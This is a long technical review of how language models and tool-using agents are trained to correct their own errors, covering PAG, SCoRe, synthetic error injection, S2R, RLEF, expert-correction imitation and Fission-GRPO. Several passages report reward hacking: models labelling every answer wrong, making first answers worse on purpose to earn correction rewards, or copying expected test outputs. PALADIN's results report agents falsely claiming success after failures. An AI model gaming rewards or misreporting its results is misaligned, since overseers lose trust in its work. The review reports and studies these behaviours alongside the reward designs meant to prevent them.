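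After PAG training, the 7-billion-parameter model recognised 94.2% of its right answers and 76.4% of its wrong ones on MATH. The same model trained with SCoRe instead recognised 74.6% and 15.2%. The smaller Qwen model trained with SCoRe recognised 14.3% and 0.4%. Random verdicts would score higher, so the smaller model probably often failed to give a readable verdict. Poor scores here may therefore reflect trouble with an unfamiliar instruction as well as poor judgement.

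PAG also gives direct evidence that later rewards can corrupt earlier behaviour. In one run, Jiang and colleagues let rewards from later attempts count towards the verdict, and the model learned to label every answer as wrong.

If later rewards count in full, a model loses little by always calling its answers wrong. When an answer is right, the model gives up the reward of 1 for a correct verdict but can earn 1 back by answering correctly again. When an answer is wrong, the model gets a chance to correct it, whereas calling it right would earn nothing and end the rollout. The team prevented this behavior by using a discount factor of 0 between steps, as SCoRe does.

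PAG also includes SCoRe's bonus, which Jiang and colleagues tested separately. Adding the bonus alone changed final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 64.7% to 64.4%. Adding it together with separate scaling of the rewards for answers and verdicts gave 65.2%. These differences are so small that the bonus may have had no real effect.

Training on longer rollouts helped a little with the plateau. Allowing four attempts in training instead of two raised accuracy after eight attempts at test time by 1.0 point.

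Other methods train one model to answer and check. *S²R* (2025) reports gains from this on seven mathematics benchmarks with three starting models. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), the model proposes and checks solutions in a single pass. It learns the format from synthetic examples, then improves through online reinforcement learning. Supervised traces can therefore be a useful start for reinforcement learning, even if they do not teach reliable correction on their own.

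Abbasloo and Cheng go further and have the model argue against its own answer, judge the argument, and then answer again. Training credits the whole rollout at once, so a badly chosen reward could again encourage deliberate mistakes. They report seeing models in their own code learn to make a first answer worse so that they could correct it.

Their final reward gives 1 point for a right first answer, 0.4 for a right verdict and 1 for a right final answer. The points for the final answer double if both the first answer and the argument's answer were wrong. A model that is right throughout gets 2.4 points, and so does one that starts wrong and then solves the problem without help from the argument, so the model gains nothing by making a deliberate mistake. First-answer accuracy did not fall during training.

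This training raised the share of right answers that Qwen kept against Gemini-3.8-flash's wrong arguments from 30.6% to 78.0%. It also made Qwen accept right arguments less often when its first answer was wrong, down from 97.0% of the time to 73.4%. The average of the two rates still rose from 63.8% to 75.7%.

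## When recorded traces are enough and when they are not

Correction traces are easiest to make when a program generates the mistakes, because nobody has to collect real ones. A team at Berkeley tested this on two tasks simple enough to check every step.

### Mistakes inserted by a program

The idea came from self-driving cars. One driving policy, trained only on good driving, drifted until the car straddled the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by shifting the camera's position at random during training and teaching the policy to steer back. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, did much the same with worked solutions:

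1. They took a correct step-by-step solution and replaced a randomly chosen step with a wrong version.
2. After the wrong step, they added the line "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. They then put back the original step and let the solution continue.

They treated 20% of the training solutions this way, with one to four errors in each, and left the other 80% correct. The model could read the wrong steps, but the training loss skipped them, so the model learned to write the corrected step and the line that recognises the mistake without learning to write the mistake itself.

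The tasks were multiplying two 4-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles in which some empty cell always has only one possible number. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of each of three small models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B), one on clean solutions only and one on the mixture.

They designed the inserted errors to resemble real model mistakes. For multiplication, they studied the mistakes of models trained on clean solutions and wrote a program that makes six kinds of error, such as dropping a carry or changing one digit. To test the program, they cut off the models' faulty solutions just before the first wrong step and had it generate 10,000 wrong versions of that step. The model's exact mistake was among these versions in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. They report no such check for Sudoku.

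The trained models were good at handling inserted errors and much worse with real ones:

| Model and task | What the model did | Inserted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognised the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected it | 99% | 40% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognised the error | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognised the error | 83% | 20% |

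Final accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points for every model. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama, well beyond chance on 1,000 problems, but did not rise for Gemma. Inserted errors therefore helped somewhat, but much less than one would expect from the results on inserted errors alone.

Even when a model announced a mistake, it often wrote the same wrong step again. The paper is inconsistent about how often this happened. It reports repetition in 25% of Qwen's failed corrections in multiplication, but also describes repetition as almost universal when the model recognised an error and failed to fix it, which would imply about 63%.

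### Why covering the errors was not enough

The coverage test checked whether the program could produce the model's own mistakes at the steps where the model had made them. In training, however, the program picked steps at random, most of which the model could get right.

A rough calculation shows how large this difference is. Qwen, trained on clean solutions, solved 92% of the seven-step multiplication problems. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, it gets about 98.8% of steps right, since 0.988⁷ is 0.92. Nearly 99 in 100 inserted errors fall on a step Qwen would have done correctly. It can fix such an error just by doing the step as usual, and it succeeded 99% of the time.

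A real error occurs at a step where the model's usual method fails. Repeating the step the same way will probably produce the same mistake, even if the model has seen that mistake corrected in other problems.

The same difference may explain the drop in recognition. An inserted error is usually text that the model would not have written, so the model can learn to flag improbable-looking steps without checking them. This would miss its own errors, which look probable because it generated them. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest instead that the model may learn to compute a step and to check it as separate skills, without learning to revise the computation when a check fails.

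They ruled out some simpler explanations. Giving the recognition and correction text up to twice the weight in training made little difference to Qwen's multiplication. Random sampling at test time also left most results unchanged. Recognition collapsed on Sudoku too, where moves are easy to check, so the failure cannot come only from steps being as hard to check as to compute.

Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised training must essentially match the learner's own errors or else supply much richer information, and that this helps explain the success of reinforcement learning. Their experiment supports the claim about supervised training better than the one about reinforcement learning, since they trained no model with reinforcement learning. They also did not fine-tune a model on its recorded real errors followed by the right steps, which would show whether better-matched traces are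 enough. The real errors in their test came from the version trained on clean solutions, so they were not strictly the tested model's own, though the two versions are closely related.

Inserted errors seem to work better when they are included in pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that pretraining on grade-school mathematics with mistakes followed immediately by corrections raised accuracy, and that the resulting models rarely made mistakes even when the data contained many. A model pretrained only on clean solutions could not learn to correct mistakes later through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

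### A small file that changed a model's behaviour

Tsui also used LoRA, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 traces written by reasoning models. This reduced the model's blind spot by 76%. The blind spot is the model's tendency to leave errors in its own replies that it would correct in a user's message.

| Source of the planted error | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Right answers after training, error in user's message | Right answers after training, error in own reply |
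|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers altered by a rule | 82.9% | 8.8% | 67.8% | 61.9% |
| GSM8K solutions with errors written by GPT-4.1 | 97.1% | 34.7% | 55.6% | 36.3% |
| Real errors from other models' solutions | 88.9% | 21.2% | 29.5% | 23.2% |

The blind spot shrank mainly because the model got better at correcting its own errors, not because it got worse at correcting users, which would also have shrunk this ratio. A blind spot of 97.1% means that the untrained model reached the right answer at most 2.9% of the time when the GSM8K error was in its own reply. After training, it did so 36.3% of the time.

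None of the three sets contains the tested model's own mistakes, so the 76% does not measure how much better the model became at fixing them. The test also cannot detect whether a model changes right answers to wrong ones, since every problem contains an error.

The conflict with *Physics of Language Models* may arise because the models started with different abilities. Llama could already correct some errors made by a user, so the traces only had to teach it to do the same with its own. Over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, yet they helped on mathematical problems, which suggests that they taught a general habit of self-correction. Ordinary fine-tuning data give little practice in this. In the five ordinary collections that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections from reasoning models, the typical example contained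 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

### More restarts with the same success rate

A model's habit of correcting itself is useful only if the corrections are good. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often models restarted their answers and whether the new attempts were better. It distracted the models by adding a fixed direction, representing an unrelated concept, to their internal activations as they wrote, so a model asked about probability might start describing body positions. Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of responses, and in about half of those the last attempt was better than the first. Llama-3.1-8B restarted in about 1% at most.

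The team then tried to teach the smaller model to restart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote examples in which a model starts off topic, admits the mistake and then answers properly. In one, an explanation of how to add fractions switched to Roman aqueducts before returning to common denominators. As in the Berkeley experiment, the training loss excluded the mistaken part. The team used LoRA to train nine versions of the smaller model, with these examples making up 10% to 90% of the data.

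Versions trained on more examples restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The total number of successful recoveries still rose because there were more restarts. The training examples used the same 38 questions as the test, so unfamiliar questions cannot explain why the success rate did not improve.

The steering may have limited the improvement, because it continued during the second attempt. When McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B an off-topic opening without steering, about 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. They did not train the smaller model under steering, and they describe the result as a test of a single recipe. Still, ordinary mistakes are similar, since the cause is usually still present when the model tries again.

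### Long reasoning traces are the strongest case for imitation

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, and it often checks its work in its solutions. Its developers distilled it by fine-tuning smaller models on about 600,000 of its traces, which are entirely off-policy for those models. If imitation could not teach self-correction, the distilled models should be poor at it.

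Distilled models are good at correcting planted errors. Tsui found that the blind spots of two distilled Llama models were 84.1% smaller on average than those of the models he compared them with. On two of the three test sets, the 70-billion-parameter version was slightly better at correcting errors in its own reply than in the user's message. The 8-billion version still had a blind spot of 49% on the simplest set.

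Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined whether such checking changes answers in normal use. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, four of them distilled, on five sets of mathematics problems. They then used a language model to find every point where a solution reached a possible answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these points. They counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

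More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% is a share of all reflections, many of which follow a correct answer, so it is not the share of wrong answers that the models fixed. A gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points is not far below the 4.4 points that SCoRe gained from revising on MATH, although the problems and models differ. The method also misses any mistake that a model fixes before it reaches a first answer, so some correct first answers may include self-correction.

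Kang and colleagues then tested what models learn from this kind of text. They made six training sets by cutting reasoning traces after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces covered about half as many problems as the one with the shortest. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and changes made during reflection for only 0.3.

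The traces in this comparison already had the correct answer at every point where the team cut them, even just after the first possible answer. The additional reflections therefore probably almost all confirmed correct answers, which gives a model little practice in fixing mistakes. Kang and colleagues suggest that these reflections help by showing several routes to the same solution. The comparison shows that a distilled model can become more accurate, and check itself at length, while hardly improving at changing wrong answers.

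### Starting with traces and continuing with rewards

Many teams now combine both kinds of training. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first trained each model on about 3,000 to 4,600 traces and then used reinforcement learning. Its most quoted result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement from 51.0% to 81.6% on the 500 MATH problems, came from the supervised stage alone, with 3,111 traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 84.4%.

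The traces avoid several of the faults described above. The wrong attempts came from the initial version of the model being trained. Each attempt was followed by a check, which usually tested the answer against the question instead of solving the problem again. Some traces had a correct first attempt that the check approved. Others had up to three wrong attempts before the correct one, and harder problems had longer traces. The training loss included the checks and the final solution but not the wrong attempts.

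| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary worked solutions | 58.0% | 41.2% | 31.0% |
| Long traces from QwQ, a stronger reasoning model | 80.2% | 60.4% | 51.4% |
| S2R's correction traces | 81.6% | 61.2% | 49.6% |
| S2R's traces, then reinforcement learning on final answers | 84.4% | 64.8% | 55.0% |

The 30-point jump occurred in one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The published version with that training scores 83.2% on the same test, so the traces probably brought out ability that the model already had. Llama gained only 1.6 points from them. S2R's traces, built around the learner's own mistakes, also had no clear advantage over QwQ's, since all the differences between those two rows could be due to chance.

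Ma and colleagues also report how often two of the models fixed wrong first answers and spoiled right ones. If those rates hold on the 500 MATH problems, the weighted-average formula from earlier gives the accuracy of the first answers:

| Model and stage | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Implied first answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, traces | 6.5% | 2.0% | 82.0% | 81.6% |
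| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, traces and rewards | 13.6% | 1.0% | 82.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2-7B, traces | 20.0% | 8.4% | 57.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, traces and rewards | 19.6% | 3.9% | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On these figures, all of the gain from 51.0% to 81.6% came from better first answers, and revision added nothing until reinforcement learning. After the supervised stage, the checks flagged 66.8% of wrong answers, yet the model fixed only 6.5% of its wrong first answers. Wu and colleagues found the same gap between noticing errors and fixing them. For the weaker Qwen2-7B, revision seems to have added 3.6 points after training on the traces alone, a little over two standard errors. Rewards then helped mainly by making the model change fewer right answers to wrong ones.

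Reinforcement learning improved the final score of all three models, though each gain is within about two standard errors. Fresh samples were not always necessary. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 61.2% to 61.6% over seven tests when trained with rewards on stored samples, compared with 62.0% to 62.4% with fresh samples and 59.3% with the traces alone. Stored samples from a recent version of the learner may be good enough for a short round of training.

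### When reinforcement learning has too little to work with

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model already sometimes produces. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reason much better in English than in Korean. When asked to correct students' wrong solutions, Llama3.1-8B succeeded 67.8% of the time in English and 34.7% in Korean.

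The team trained three models on Korean mathematics with reinforcement learning that rewarded the final answer and the format, without SCoRe's separate second attempt. For each test, they then gave each trained model 100 problems it had first failed, along with the wrong solutions, and counted how many it corrected. In a second experiment, they first fine-tuned the models on up to 1,000 solutions with self-correction, written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The solutions started in English, then mixed English and Korean, and ended in Korean. The fine-tuning changed only about 100 neurons that matter for processing Korean.

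| Model and test | Rewards only | Fine-tuning, then rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 4% | 60% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 29% | 68% |

With 100 problems in each cell, five of these six differences are far too large to be chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model must already reason well enough for reinforcement learning to work. But the fine-tuning data were correction traces, so the models got better at reasoning in Korean and saw examples of self-correction at the same time. Fine-tuning on Korean solutions without corrections would have separated the two.

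The exception is Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The team explains that this model solves most of the problems without needing to correct anything. That explanation fits poorly with the test, which used problems the model had failed, unless the trained model solved them from scratch without visibly revising the old solution.

The method of training on the traces also mattered. LoRA raised Llama's score on Korean GSM8K from 57.5% to 69.1%, but its success rate in correcting students' solutions only rose from 34.7% to 35.1%. Continued pretraining on the same data raised the correction rate to 41.0%, and changing only the selected neurons raised it to 43.2%. LoRA again improved first answers far more than correction, although here the model was correcting students' mistakes rather than its own.

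### Choosing between traces and practice

Recorded traces are a reasonable choice for a model that can correct itself but seldom does. They also suit projects that need higher accuracy regardless of how the model achieves it, and they can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They are a poor choice on their own if the model must reliably fix the mistakes it makes in use.

A few checks are worth making before training on a file of traces:

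- Take problems that the model gets wrong and sample several new answers to each. If the right answer almost never appears, the model needs to learn the task, or use a tool, before it can learn to revise.
- Find out who made the mistakes in the file, and at which steps. Errors placed at random mostly fall on steps that the learner can already do.
- Make sure that some first attempts are right, and that the text after them does not simply repeat them. STaR without such examples went on spoiling right answers, and repeated text made RISE's results worse.
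- Set aside fresh attempts by the learner, both right and wrong, for testing. A test made only of inserted errors would have made Qwen's multiplication look almost perfect.
- Fine-tune a second copy on plain correct solutions of the same total length. If it does as well, the corrections in the traces are adding nothing.

After a trial run, the diagnostic tests described earlier can point to a remedy. Few of these remedies have been compared directly with the alternatives, so the ones in the table are starting points.

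| Result on fresh attempts | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| First answers improve, but the fix rate does not | The traces taught the task and not revision | Keep the model if accuracy is all that matters. Otherwise, train on revisions of its current attempts. |
| The model fixes saved or inserted errors but not its new ones | Distribution mismatch | Collect new attempts from the current model and repeat, as RISE does, or use multi-turn reinforcement learning. |
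| It says that an answer is wrong, then repeats it | It notices the error but has no other way to solve the problem | Add corrections from a stronger model, or feedback from a tool. Use rewards if sampling sometimes finds a right revision. |
| It copies its first answer, and many wrong answers remain | Behaviour collapse | Remove duplicated answers from the traces, or hold first attempts in place while rewarding second ones, as in SCoRe's first stage. |
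| It fixes more wrong answers but also spoils more right ones | It has learned to change answers without judging them | Add right first attempts, and reward correct verdicts as PAG does. |
| It changes little, and few wrong answers remain | It may be doing its checking before it answers | Leave it alone, and test it on harder problems. |

Before starting reinforcement learning, it also helps to estimate how often the model will produce a correct revision to reinforce. Suppose it writes 16 revisions of each wrong answer. If each revision has a 1% chance of being right, at least one succeeds for only 15% of the wrong answers, because 1 − 0.99¹⁶ is 0.15. For the other 85%, every revision gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. At a 10% chance per revision, the share with at least one success rises to 81%. A short round of fine-tuning on traces can be worthwhile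 just to raise the chance per revision from 1% to 10%, even if the traces alone would never make the model good at correcting itself.

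## Agents that act over many steps: recovering from their own errors

In the tasks described so far, a wrong first answer did little lasting harm because it stayed in the context as text, and the model could ignore it and solve the problem again. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a booking system, so its errors can also change the environment in which it has to finish the task. Recovery means bringing the task and the environment back to an acceptable state after the agent's own error.

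*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B had to change directories and move files. One of its commands partly succeeded, but the model did not take the change into account and repeated invalid commands until the conversation broke down. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it recognised the error but made up a parameter that the tool did not have. After training on its own failed tool calls, it searched for the files before trying again.

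An agent that doesn't notice an error keeps building on it, and may not fix it until 20 or 30 steps later. A reward for the final result gives little information about which step was at fault. But tools often return error messages or test results, so the agent doesn't have to find every error unaided.

### Reinforcement learning with test results

Competitive programming is a simple place to study this feedback, because each attempt is a complete new program and a failed one leaves nothing to clean up. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Llama 3.1 models on such problems with multi-turn reinforcement learning. Each run goes as follows:

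1. The model writes a program, and the training system runs it on a few public tests.
2. If a test fails, the model sees the error message, or the expected and actual output, and writes another program. It has three attempts in all.
3. When a program passes the public tests or the attempts run out, the system also runs private tests that the model never sees.

The reward is 1 if the last program passes every test and −1 if it fails any, with a penalty of 0.2 for each response that contains no valid code. Without the private tests, the model could earn the reward by copying the expected outputs from the feedback into its program.

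Later rewards count in full towards earlier attempts here. A similar choice made SCoRe collapse into copying, but copying earns a low reward in this setting, because a program that has failed a public test will normally fail it again and a model that keeps repeating it ends with −1. A run also stops once the public tests pass, so the model is rarely asked to revise a program that already works.

In the comparison below, each model gets three responses per problem, either as independent programs or as successive attempts with feedback. Scores are the share of the 165 test problems solved.

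| Model | Three independent programs | Up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, feedback gave almost no advantage over sampling more programs. After training, the advantage was 6.3 points for the small model and 9.8 for the large one. Two passages in the paper give the large model's final score as 38.0%, which would make its advantage 7.7. The small model got worse when it sampled programs independently, so all of its improvement came from the later attempts.

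Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models were using the feedback by replacing it with test results from unrelated problems. The models then repaired far fewer programs, but the chance that at least one of ten runs at a problem succeeded fell only slightly. Some of the skill is therefore targeted repair, and some is a tendency to try a different program. The untrained models had often resubmitted the same program, even when shown its errors.

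Training without feedback raised the 8B model's score only from 10.5% to 10.9%. In that version, the model always made three attempts and saw no test results, which is close to intrinsic self-correction.

Imitating successful runs also did poorly. The team collected 313,639 such runs from the untrained 70B model and fine-tuned both models on the final programs, with any earlier attempts in context. The 70B model fell from 27.5% to 27.2% and the 8B model from 10.5% to 10.0%. The 70B model was imitating its own runs, recorded before training, much like the traces in the STaR experiments.

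A separate repair model did somewhat better. Gehring and colleagues saved 1.48 million failed programs while training an 8B model on single attempts, paired each with a correct solution to the same problem, and fine-tuned a second 8B model on the pairs. Adding this repair model raised the score from 10.9% to 12.6%. A single model trained with rewards to both write and repair programs reached 16.0%. The repair model achieved a third of that gain, even though it learned from real mistakes made at every stage of the first model's training.

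### Handing the task to an expert partway through

Repairing a bug in a real codebase takes many more steps. The agent has to find the right file, edit it, run tests and submit a patch, and a run can last 80 turns. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, adapted DAgger to this setting. To make one training example, they

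1. let the student model start the task,
2. switch to a stronger expert model at a turn drawn at random from 0 to 30,
3. let the expert finish,
4. keep the run only if the patch passes all the unit tests, and
5. fine-tune the student on the expert's turns, with the student's turns left in the context but excluded from the loss.

The expert receives the whole history, rewritten in its own format, with no indication that another model wrote the first part. It then completes the task, so the result can be tested, whereas classic DAgger collects one expert action for each state.

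In one run, the task was to fix yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. Its setting for files to ignore accepted a single string but not a list. The student spent 29 turns searching the code and viewing the same three files in chunks. It opened the file with the bug several times but never identified the cause. The expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then took over, read the rest of that file, found the check that rejected lists, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and fixed it.

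Here the expert corrected an unproductive search before the student had edited anything, so there was nothing to undo. Random switching will produce some runs in which the student has already made a bad edit, but Lauffer and colleagues don't report how many.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the reported relative improvement over plain imitation is 14% for a student model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The 32B student solved 172 issues after fine-tuning on 2,000 ordinary expert runs, and 195 after fine-tuning on a mixture of 961 corrected and 961 ordinary runs. That is a gain of 4.6 percentage points, or about one and a half standard errors if the two scores vary independently. Fine-tuning on corrected runs alone produced worse results than the mixture.

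Lauffer and colleagues also compared early and late switches. Students trained on switches at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the tasks, respectively. The team concludes that later switches help more, but the highest and lowest results differ by 8 tasks out of 500.

### How far the student drifts from the expert

The case for these corrections rests on the claim that students end up in situations that expert runs don't cover. To measure this, Lauffer and colleagues ran each model 50 times on each of 10 tasks. They converted the history up to each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers with a text-embedding model, which places similar texts close together. They then fitted a normal distribution to the student's histories and another to the expert's, and calculated the Fréchet distance between them. In its usual squared form, this is

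d² = |μₛ − μₑ|² + tr(Σₛ + Σₑ − 2(ΣₛΣₑ)^½),

where μₛ and μₑ are the average positions of the student's and the expert's histories, Σₛ and Σₑ describe how the histories spread around them, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Samples of the expert's runs stayed close to each other throughout, so longer histories alone don't explain the growth. Both students had already trained on thousands of the expert's runs.

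The exact values are not very reliable, because each distribution was fitted to only 10 histories at a time. A greater distance also doesn't necessarily mean more error. Lauffer points out in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that a student will also move away from the expert's runs if it takes a different approach without making an outright mistake.

### Whose actions the student should imitate

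The team also fine-tuned the students on runs the students had completed without help, after discarding runs that failed any test and the most repetitive of the rest. This made little difference for the 7B student but severely reduced the 32B student's performance.

In a related test, the 32B student solved 31.2% of the tasks before any of this training, 40.0% after training on the expert's turns alone, and 31.8% after training on both the expert's turns and its own. Imitating its own turns therefore cancelled almost all of the benefit.

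Lauffer attributes the harm to bad habits in successful runs. Some tasks are easy enough that an agent can read the same file over and over and still pass the tests, and imitation then reinforces the rereading along with the fix. The team therefore dropped any run with the same action three times in a row or with 20 or more consecutive file views. Without this filter, the 32B model's score fell from 40.0% to 36.4%, although the filter removed fewer than 4% of its runs. (The published yamllint run has more than 20 file views in a row, so the rule as described would have excluded it.)

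These results show that on-policy data is not always better for training, although people often say it is. An imitation example consists of a situation and an action to copy. Training helped when the situations came from the student and the actions came from the expert, as in the corrected runs. Training on the student's unaided runs did harm, even though they were more on-policy because the student also chose the actions. Fine-tuning Llama 70B on its own successful programs also brought no gain.

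Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own actions, but it makes those that lead to failure less likely. When the only reward comes at the end, it can't separate the useful steps of a successful run from the wasted ones, so it may reinforce both.

### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

Lauffer and colleagues collected their corrections in a single round, so the student's part of each run went out of date as training progressed. Li and colleagues repeated the collection five times and stayed closer to classic DAgger. At every turn, the teacher proposes an action, which the agent carries out with probability β. Otherwise, the agent carries out the student's action. Either way, the student trains on the teacher's proposal.

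The team set β to 1.0 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three. They dropped runs that ended without a valid patch, but did not require the patch to pass the tests. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The table shows the share of tasks solved among the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the team could run.

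| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Training can go badly at first, because a weak student soon reaches situations where there is little useful left to teach.

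Turn-by-turn mixing beat imitation by 4.4 points for the 4B student and 6.4 for the 8B student, or about 1.5 and 2.2 standard errors if the scores vary independently. Its lead over the version in which the teacher finishes the task could be due to chance. The imitation baseline also trained on less data, 684 successful runs compared with up to 2,560 mixed ones. When Li and colleagues matched the number of training samples for the 4B student and tested on 100 tasks, mixing still scored higher, 26% to 19%.

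This result is only weak evidence against reinforcement learning. The team used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several runs of the same task, on only 293 tasks, and the student models could solve few of them. If all eight runs of a task fail, GRPO has no successful run to compare them with.

Even in the last round, the teacher took 60% of the turns, so an unbroken stretch of student turns lasted about 1.7 turns on average (1 / 0.6). The student encountered many situations where it had just made one or two poor moves, but almost none where it had been lost for 29 turns. This may be enough to stop small errors from growing, but it provides little practice in recovering from a long series of them.

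### Training on failed tool calls

Neither of these studies of software agents measures how often an agent recovers from its own errors. Zhang and colleagues come closer in their work on tool errors. They define the recovery rate as the share of tasks with at least one execution error that end in success. On BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, Claude Sonnet 4 had a recovery rate of more than 50%, and untrained Qwen3-8B had a rate of about 20%.

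Their method, Fission-GRPO, adds a second round of practice to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a tool call. The reward for each one depends on its format, its length and how well it matches a reference call, and the match gains weight as training goes on.
2. Any call that is not fully correct gets an error message. A program writes the message if the format is wrong. Otherwise, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B model writes it, having seen both the failed call and the correct one.
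3. With the failed call and the message in its context, the model makes several new attempts, and training rewards them in the same way.

Training uses the newest errors first, so the model practices on mistakes close to its current ones. The second round also helps with calls that the model nearly always gets wrong, because its attempts vary more after an error message, which again gives GRPO differences to compare.

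| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.80% | 19.37% | 28.75% |
| GRPO | 17.12% | 36.38% | 42.75% |
| Fission-GRPO with one fixed error message | 17.75% | 37.25% | 44.00% |
| Fission-GRPO with specific messages | 20.38% | 40.87% | 46.75% |

With Fission-GRPO, Qwen3-8B's recovery rate rose by an average of 5.7 points and its rate of success without any error rose by 1.75 points, so the method mainly improved recovery. Extra computation does not explain the gain, because with 432 updates each, GRPO scored 41.75% and Fission-GRPO scored 46.75%.

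Most of the benefit depended on specific messages, which may be more helpful than real ones. Zhang and colleagues had two people check 100 of the messages, and the checkers judged that 96% did not give away the answer. However, the paper's example of an acceptable message, that a parameter "expects value OPEN", includes the value the model should write.

A bigger difference from real use is that every wrong call in the second round produces an error message, whereas a real booking system will accept a well-formed request for the wrong date and confirm it. During training, the model therefore never makes a mistake that looks like a success. It also never has to reverse a mistake, because no real tool carries out its failed calls.

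In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to recover from a different kind of error, tool faults such as timeouts and malformed replies. They inserted these faults into recorded tool-use sessions and had GPT-5 write a recovery for each one, which produced more than 50,000 traces. They then fine-tuned the agent on these traces, giving extra weight to the recovery steps. When the trained agent encounters an error during use, it also looks up the most similar case in a bank of about 55 failures and applies the recovery stored there.

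The team measured both how often the agent recovered and how often it falsely claimed success after a failure. The results for Gemma-3-12B were:

| Version | Failures recovered | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.8% | 71.0% |
| Trained, without the bank of failures | 61.4% | 34.9% |
| Trained, with the bank | 89.7% | 17.5% |

Recorded traces were very effective here, perhaps because the faults lay in the tools rather than in the model's judgement. The right response to a timeout is much the same for any model, so distribution mismatch should matter less. But because the faults lay in the tools, the results don't show that the agent can recover from its own bad decisions.

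The measurements also need some caution because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries in the training data, simulated the tools during testing, and graded the results against guidelines that list the expected recovery strategies. An agent that had learned GPT-5's style of recovery would have an advantage. The two shares in the last row of the table add up to more than 100%, but they shouldn't overlap, because an agent that has really recovered from a failure is not making a false claim. Either the grader counted some failures twice or the two shares are percentages of different totals.

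### Damage that the scores can miss

The five methods differ in whose errors they use, what they reward or imitate, and whether anyone measured recovery separately from finished tasks:

| Study | Source of the errors | What training rewards or imitates | Separate measure of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehring and colleagues | The current model | Reward for passing all tests at the end | Programs repaired at the second and third attempts |
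| Lauffer and colleagues | The student before this training | Expert's turns in runs that pass the tests | None |
| Li and colleagues | The current student, between teacher turns | Teacher's action at every turn | None |
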